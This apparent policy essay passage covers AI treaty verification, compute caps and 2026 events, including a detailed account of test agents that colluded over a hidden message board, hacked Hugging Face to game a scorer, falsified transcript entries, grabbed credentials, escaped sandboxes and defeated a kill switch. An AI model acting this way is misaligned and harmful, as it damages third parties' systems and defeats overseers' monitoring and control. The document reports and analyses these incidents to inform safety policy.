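He does have more evidence here, because states have a long record with arms control, but the record is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts in their nuclear arsenals. The Soviet Union also signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. This history suggests that an agreement on AI would be difficult and that someone might cheat, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible. By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slowdown himself.

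Even a small chance of agreement could be worth pursuing. Suppose building superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a verified halt would avoid it. Negotiations with a one in ten chance of success would then lower the overall risk to 18 percent. They would give a rival no advantage, provided nobody had to stop before the inspectors were in place.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

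MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles of the proposed treaty, which would limit the number of calculations used in training, since inspectors can look for chips more easily than they can predict what a model will be able to do. Training runs above 10^22 calculations would need monitoring. The treaty would forbid using more than 10^23 to refine an existing model, or more than 10^24 for any training. The last limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the treaty would rule out new versions of every model that law covers.

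The lower a limit is, the harder it would be for inspectors to enforce. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 managed in training. A developer would need about 100,000 of these chips to reach 10^26 calculations in a month, and they would use as much electricity as a small city, which would be very hard to hide. Reaching 10^24 in the same time would take only 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building.

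A higher limit would be easier to enforce, but better algorithms would soon undermine it. If developers each year need only a third as many calculations as the year before to get the same result, then in a little over four years a training run of 10^24 calculations will achieve what takes 10^26 today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

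Still, a simple cap on the size of training runs could delay AI progress by years. Suppose the largest runs would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, in addition to the threefold annual gain from algorithms. If runs were frozen at their current size, improvements that would have taken five years would take about twelve.

Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. If he is right, control over chips is the kind of enforcement he says is missing. Inspecting chips would require more cooperation than withholding them, because each country would have to admit inspectors and account for the chips it already had. Inspection would also become harder as more countries learned to make their own chips.

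*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for a ban on superintelligence. The first article of MIRI's proposed treaty is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons but let five countries keep theirs. A ban on superintelligence would make no such exception, so it would be fairer but would ask more of the strongest countries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by someone who helped write MIRI's proposal, says the precedents show only that a treaty isn't a crazy idea, not that one would be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the version in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration by people who are not policymakers.

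Enforcement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments might have to destroy an illegal data centre if a country refused to close it. Reason's reviewer thinks such a ban would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". This is a serious drawback, especially if the country that refused had nuclear weapons. A cap on only the largest training runs would require less intrusive enforcement, but it would leave more of the danger from AI in place.

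### Facts and acceptable risk

Critics thought Amodei had misrepresented them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of a machine with one narrow goal a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals is irrelevant, and that an AI with one goal is just easier to explain. A library's system that resists shutdown to protect one manuscript would resist just as much if its goal were to protect a hundred.

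That reply doesn't fully answer Amodei, who also argues that training can teach a model how to go about a task, as well as what to achieve. A programming model might write code in the usual way without considering whether to seize more computers, even if having them would help. Mowshowitz expects such habits to disappear as systems become more capable. The disagreement is factual, so experiments on successive models could provide evidence, but none could settle it for a system much stronger than any yet built.

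Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if alignment might be extremely difficult unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Amodei has a reason to be cautious about laws, since they burden people who don't believe in the danger and can provoke a backlash, but that reason doesn't apply to what Anthropic chooses to build. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei doesn't even propose preparing to slow down in case the evidence arrives.

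Part of the dispute is over the odds of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain with present methods, while Amodei puts it at 10 to 25 percent. He has promised to stop if nobody could build AI safely, so accepting their estimate would commit him to much of their conclusion.

*An International Agreement* recommends the treaty even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent. Amodei is willing to proceed at odds like these, partly for the benefits and partly because he is terrified of a dictatorship armed with powerful AI. How much risk someone will accept to prevent such a dictatorship depends on how bad they think it would be. Extinction is permanent, while a dictatorship might one day fall, even if AI made that much less likely.

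## Summer 2026: incidents, resignations and a training pause

In January 2026, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before anyone took much stronger action on AI. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. By the end of September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases, and OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models. Company leaders, who had mostly warned about future systems, were now also worried about the ones they were running.

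### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and submit a hidden code as proof. Each agent should have been working alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

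On July 8 an agent found a way to leave messages for the other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. They divided up the work, recruited newcomers and argued over shared resources. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

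OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. METR found that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they had read a published description of the test and expected a further check on how they got the codes. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

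The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also used four accounts on other services and took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

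OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. It also hadn't applied other protections to these tests, including the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

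These results are reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about OpenAI's labs. Developers will always have a reason to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, and they test their newest models this way first.

### How far to trust the investigation

METR's report is the best outside evidence about the attack, but OpenAI had some control over it. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential material. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its effort not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

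The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators with the same title as the report, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal research model did most of the rest.

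### Misalignment, but not a takeover

The attack supports several steps in the older argument that AI is dangerous. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, but many agents pursued a passing score instead. In a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat had become more common and sometimes earned rewards. Like the agent that ran to the coin's old position, the model had learned something that worked in training but was not what its developers wanted.

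In a small example of instrumental convergence, some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might help the group. They adopted this aim without being given it, because such resources were useful for many different tasks.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon took part. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. So their training had some effect, but not enough to control what the group did.

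About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR saw only small, obvious attempts at this, but cannot rule out that it missed more skillful ones. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is less reassuring for a company like OpenAI, which uses automated systems to supervise its models.

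The attack does not show that AI is an existential danger. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were planning for anything beyond it. Their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended. Hugging Face, an ordinary company with no special defences against a swarm of agents, stopped them within days. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and he thought that even damage on that scale would more likely than not fail to lead to permanent disempowerment. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

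Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. This should worry people who expect short, narrow tasks to keep AI safe. If copies of a model can adopt one another's goals, developers can't assume that each copy will care only about the job they gave it.

### Other companies and other targets

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Two were versions of Claude and the third was an internal research model. Meta reported in early August that one of its models had got around another company's security. ABC7 San Francisco notes that people had disabled some guardrails in both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

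OpenAI and the two other companies all gave capable agents difficult tasks and relied on sandboxes to contain them. OpenAI's mistakes can't explain what happened at the other two.

OpenAI then searched its records and found dozens more incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some affected American and Australian government websites, and that in others agents had put ChatGPT users' private images on the internet. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

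That number measures how often the agents exceeded their instructions, not how much harm they did. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, agents found already-public information and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the commission's statement that the agents accessed nothing private. Even so, by September Amodei was warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, and citing this danger to argue for a slowdown.

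### AI that helps to build AI

Company leaders also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, the process Good had expected to end in an intelligence explosion. On September 6, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". The same day, its chief scientist published an essay about what might follow.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep improving at its recent speed until it drives its own development. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023, and fears that nobody is prepared for them.

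His main reason is that alignment may not carry over to new situations. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour while it learns to do tasks, but this depends on the training covering the right situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. Developers can also use training text to give a model a good character. But if they then train it intensively on very difficult goals, it may learn to bend its principles to reach them.

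Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends heavily on reading its models' reasoning. Pachocki, its chief scientist, says this is becoming less dependable too. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and actions that developers have to supervise, which may teach them to hide what they are thinking. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the July attack early, but Pachocki expects such monitors to work less well on stronger models unless researchers improve them.

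Pachocki thinks defence is the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computers from other AI. He says OpenAI concentrates on automating research because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he also writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

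His essay doesn't include the internal results behind his forecast, but OpenAI published some related figures. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding help sessions for technical problems because agents now solved most of them.

These figures show that AI is changing how researchers work, but they don't measure how much it speeds up progress. Some of the extra experiments may be ones nobody would have bothered to run before. The August record also came soon after a two-week pause in some training, so it could include work that the pause delayed. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. When agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once.

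OpenAI announced on September 8 that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Two days earlier, Pachocki had written that the company was not prioritizing mathematical research, because automating AI and alignment research was more urgent. The proof shows that AI can now solve problems that the best human researchers had failed to solve. Mathematicians can check a proof, but there is no similar way to check that a new model will stay safe once it is more capable than the people testing it. Pachocki says that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others.

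METR made a more direct estimate from Anthropic's private report, calculating that progress had nearly doubled. If AI doubled the speed of research and then had no further effect, three years would bring six years of progress. If the speed kept doubling every year, to four and then eight times the normal rate, the same three years would bring fourteen. Only the second case resembles the start of an intelligence explosion, and a single estimate of the current speed isn't enough to distinguish the two. Even the first case would halve the time available for safety research, unless AI speeds that up as well.

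### Warnings from staff

Many employees were also raising the alarm, not only a few dissenters. In July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter that Constantin counts among the calls leading up to OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute had counted only 15 current staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those who signed the Superintelligence Statement the previous autumn. The two texts were different, so the gap doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

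Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios. He accused both of gambling with people's lives by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here". In the same post, he gave his estimate of the risk and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company. The two men seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether a careful person should help build the technology, the question that divided Legg and Yudkowsky in 2008.

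Hubinger's admission is more useful evidence than a resignation, which shows that someone feels strongly. The head of a company's alignment research is in a good position to know whether the company has a plan, and has little reason to deny it if it does.

Several people responsible for safety had also left OpenAI by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures are weaker evidence than Coxon's public explanation.

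Other senior staff stayed at OpenAI and also issued warnings. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, described agents that might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's control. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, responded to the warnings by pointing out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. Those efforts are hard to reconcile with Pachocki's call for auditors to enforce safety standards.

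### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI paused part of its AI development for two weeks from late July, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first time it had done so over safety. It paused again in September.

| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason** | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | An agent in a supposedly offline test reached a public chatbot |
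| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to release | Training of the most capable models, and all other use of them, including tests |
| **How long** | Two weeks, though the largest planned training run stayed on hold | Until October 1, six days after the announcement |
| **Changes before resuming** | Stronger barriers around test systems and much wider monitoring | No internet access, and repairs to flaws that AI agents found when OpenAI had them try to break out |

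On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task sent questions to a chatbot. The incident was minor in itself, but the agent had got past the stronger barriers and monitoring that OpenAI had announced less than five weeks earlier, on August 18. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

OpenAI said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for others. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI set them and decided when it had met them. It also said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

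The company has not said how much the September pause cost, though it says it lost ground to competitors by stopping. After the earlier pause, OpenAI said that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That extra computing is needed long after a pause ends, so it may be a better sign of how much OpenAI is prepared to give up for safety.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the first pause. She argued that a slowdown should last long enough to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than for a fixed period. By that test, the September pause could have been long enough even though it lasted only days. The August safeguards, however, were not good enough. OpenAI also released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after deciding it might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

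The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could stop for a year, which would cost far more and give competitors time to overtake it. Washington was also unlikely to make everyone stop together. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and Trump told reporters later that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

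OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had restarted more than three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

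## September to December 2026: proposals to slow development

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company decided for itself when to start again. On September 12, between the two pauses, Dario Amodei proposed that all the leading companies slow down together, and for much longer.

In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face, though it did little damage, convinced him that more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could turn the entire internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of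 damage.

That is far less severe than extinction, but Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing. Faster AI research would leave less time to prepare for it.

Amodei proposes "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would verify this. He would use the extra time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". For instance, before anyone builds a stronger swarm, researchers could find out why a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack when most took part, and whether retraining makes refusal more common. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI.

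His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would work with their governments' help to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance.

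Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators don't slow development, so this was the easiest of the three steps for a company in a race. It may still be the most important, because a company that promises to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to know whether they have.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). An embedded evaluator would see some of what the company leaves out. The job would include checking that the company keeps its safety promises, reporting incidents, and examining how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave.

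In May, an OpenAI team noticed an unauthorised message board. An evaluator who attended the team's meetings might have asked who else knew about it, a question that an outsider who received only the finished safety report would have had no reason to ask.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. METR, which assesses Anthropic, can't fine the company or withdraw its licence. It can publish criticism, but it has a reason to be polite because it relies on being invited back. METR acknowledged this pressure after the Hugging Face investigation.

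Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators can't make a company stop, and Amodei seems to agree, since he wants governments to make evaluation compulsory. Voluntary evaluators can still make it harder for a company to hide a reason for stopping, which would help a regulator if one existed.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, just after Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats may pass AI legislation that had stalled under the Republicans, though President Trump might resist it. Amodei offered an early outline of such a law. Parekh (2026) gives the fullest summary in *AI* and says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the proposed law with what Anthropic does so far.

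| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training | Lets METR assess its models and safety practices, with no power to block them |
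| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory for the companies it covers | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

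The second principle fixes a weakness in Amodei's June proposal, which covered only a power to block releases. The new version would let the government stop training, a stronger power than the one Anthropic resisted in California in 2024.

He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that a company shouldn't escape liability for harm just because it complied with the law. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted a federal agreement to satisfy California's rules. A company that supported regulation mainly for protection from lawsuits and fifty sets of state laws would be unlikely to take his position.

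### How the speed limit would work

When a company finishes a better model, it can immediately use that model to write code, design experiments and improve the next one. The speed limit would make the company wait before doing this, but its staff could still use older models for the same work. The figures below are therefore the longest delays each rule could cause.

| Time to build the next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
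|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 5 days | 19 days (almost 4 times as long) | 95 days (19 times as long) |

The rule would therefore barely slow today's progress but would greatly slow an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build its first new model, then builds each later model in half the time of the one before. Without a wait, it could build any number of models in under 360 days, much as intelligence becomes infinite at month 18 in Bostrom's equation. With a 14-day wait, it could build at most 26 models in a year. With a 90-day wait, it could build four, which would give people time to examine each one.

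The rule limits how often AI can improve itself but not how much it improves each time. A very capable model might improve enormously as soon as the wait ended. The law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. Anthropic still uses a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and it isn't always clear which research that covers. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research.

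Fourteen days is a short time to find out what is wrong with a model. OpenAI took twelve days to connect its models to the Hugging Face attack after the agents began leaving one another messages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He thinks models can't yet build their successors without people, but could soon.

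### What Anthropic gave up

Delaying its next model probably hurts Anthropic more than the 14-day wait. It had planned to begin pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, in November. It will now begin in January at the earliest, and later if Amodei isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. He says no incident prompted the decision. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, whose lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months.

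Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving Anthropic's models to alignment, security and safeguards, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following, including some of the most senior. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. That total doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it supports Amodei's argument that companies could make good use of extra time. It is also concerning that a company known for caution had so much to fix.

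The six-week delay may slow progress by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. The model they begin training in January may be better than the one they would have begun in November. The pause in general releases, by contrast, affects sales. Anthropic says this pause will last until the company has improved the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

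The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, recalled Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider debate that was needed. The November measures are too short to test that view. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

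### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The idea of limiting how smart AI can get had been circulating for some time. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes people from the leading companies, governments and nonprofits discussing it at a conference in Berkeley in early October.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that keeping people in control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before moving past each capability threshold.

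The argument for a limit goes further than most earlier warnings from the companies because it applies even to perfectly aligned AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the claim that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, there would be a reason to hold back even if OpenAI's superalignment team had succeeded. Suppose a superintelligence honestly advised a government to redesign its banking system and nobody could follow the reasoning. Ministers could accept or refuse the advice, but they couldn't judge it, so they would no longer really be in control.

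They suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible threshold, and it may be close, given the weaknesses in monitoring that Pachocki, METR and Redwood Research had already described. OpenAI doesn't say whether its current models would pass such a test.

Constantin observes that the post also omits the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes called OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what the proposal now requires, but it is too dismissive of the principle, which would rule out some systems even if they were safe in every other way. OpenAI's 2023 plan was more definite, since it at least called for international inspectors.

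### Can perplexity measure intelligence?

A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which has nothing to do with the search engine of that name. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how badly they do it on text they haven't seen. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

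and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Take a text of three tokens. If a model gave the right ones probabilities of 50, 25 and 12.5 percent, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three 50 percent would have a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers' techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. To predict the next line of a proof well, a model has to pick up some mathematics. He therefore thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's scores to start the discussion, though competitors can see from them where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity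 of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7, for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

Better algorithms wouldn't weaken a cap on perplexity, because the cap applies to the result of training rather than its inputs. This gives perplexity a clear advantage over computing power, the measure used in SB 53 and MIRI's proposed treaty.

But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining, by teaching models to reason at length, which perplexity doesn't capture. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stop near GPT-4's score, they could still have built far more capable models without breaking the agreement. A perplexity limit would also give companies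 a good reason to put their effort into the later stages of training.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, and both give the whole text the same probability. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8, the second has 1.0, although they predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character would fix this, but the choice of text matters as much. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, which other companies can't see, and its models may be better than others at predicting code by OpenAI's engineers. If every company used a public text, it would soon end up in some company's training data. An embedded evaluator with a secret collection of texts could test every company's models on the same material.

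Also, nobody knows which abilities come with which perplexity score. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each ability would appear. A regulator could forbid a perplexity below some number without knowing whether the dangerous abilities begin just above it or far below it.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects to measuring intelligence at all. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that Shane Legg and a colleague collected some 70 definitions of it. But a limit doesn't need a definition of intelligence. Speed limits work because faster cars do more damage, whether or not speed measures a car's quality. Brock's objection is stronger against OpenAI's first principle, which concerns how far AI exceeds people. Models much weaker than today's already predict tokens better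 than people do, so perplexity can be used to compare models with each other, but not to tell when one has gone too far beyond human understanding.

It is more useful as an early warning. The scores improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is better still, so outsiders learned that pretraining was speeding up before they could try the resulting model. For this reason, Mowshowitz wants every company to publish its scores, even if the scores can't yet be compared. Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities, but Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a specific measure.

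### The law against agreeing

American companies can't simply meet and agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to release nothing better before June, a court might treat the promise like an agreement between two manufacturers to limit supply. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their profession's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not accept the danger of competition itself as a defence.

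*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model fails pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume only after they have studied the danger and put safeguards in place. The paper considers several versions, from purely voluntary pauses to a legal requirement, and names antitrust law as a major obstacle.

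A law would avoid the obstacle, because companies obeying the same statute haven't made an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt safety agreements. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company is also free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for companies to ask the government for help, but it does not justify vague requests. OpenAI could tell Congress which limit, inspector and penalty it wants in a statute without making any agreement with Anthropic. Amodei's request for a wait of 60 to 90 days is similarly specific.

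### The White House Accord

Washington at first called the September essay's idea a hoax, according to Parekh. But on September 29 the White House announced an Accord on Super Intelligence, with six signatories and four layers of controls. The companies agreed to set standards and best practices for making their systems safer, and the accord encouraged arrangements like Amodei's embedded evaluators.

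Like the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in 2023, the accord has no legal force. It might still be useful, because a company that has publicly accepted outside evaluators will find it awkward to refuse them, and because it gives the companies an official setting in which to discuss common standards. Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals. But the Sherman Act still applies to the companies, and any of them can leave the accord without penalty.

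On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that defines "Super Intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" already covers. Under that definition, OpenAI's limit on superintelligence would apply to all AI systems, including spam filters. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, reports that Washington has pressed other countries to adopt the term, and that a committee of the International Monetary Fund settled on "advanced intelligence technologies". She objects that if every AI system is called superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which closer checks should begin.

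### The United Nations and China

Altman and Amodei both took their case to the United Nations. Constantin reports that in September, Altman told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The American government moved only slightly in that direction. During a Chinese state visit that month, the White House announced a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

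A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into American hospital computer systems, Beijing could explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The hotline wouldn't stop either country from training the next model. Amodei applauded the hotline and credited the White House with encouraging further cooperation, but Trump has refused a wider agreement with China on AI.

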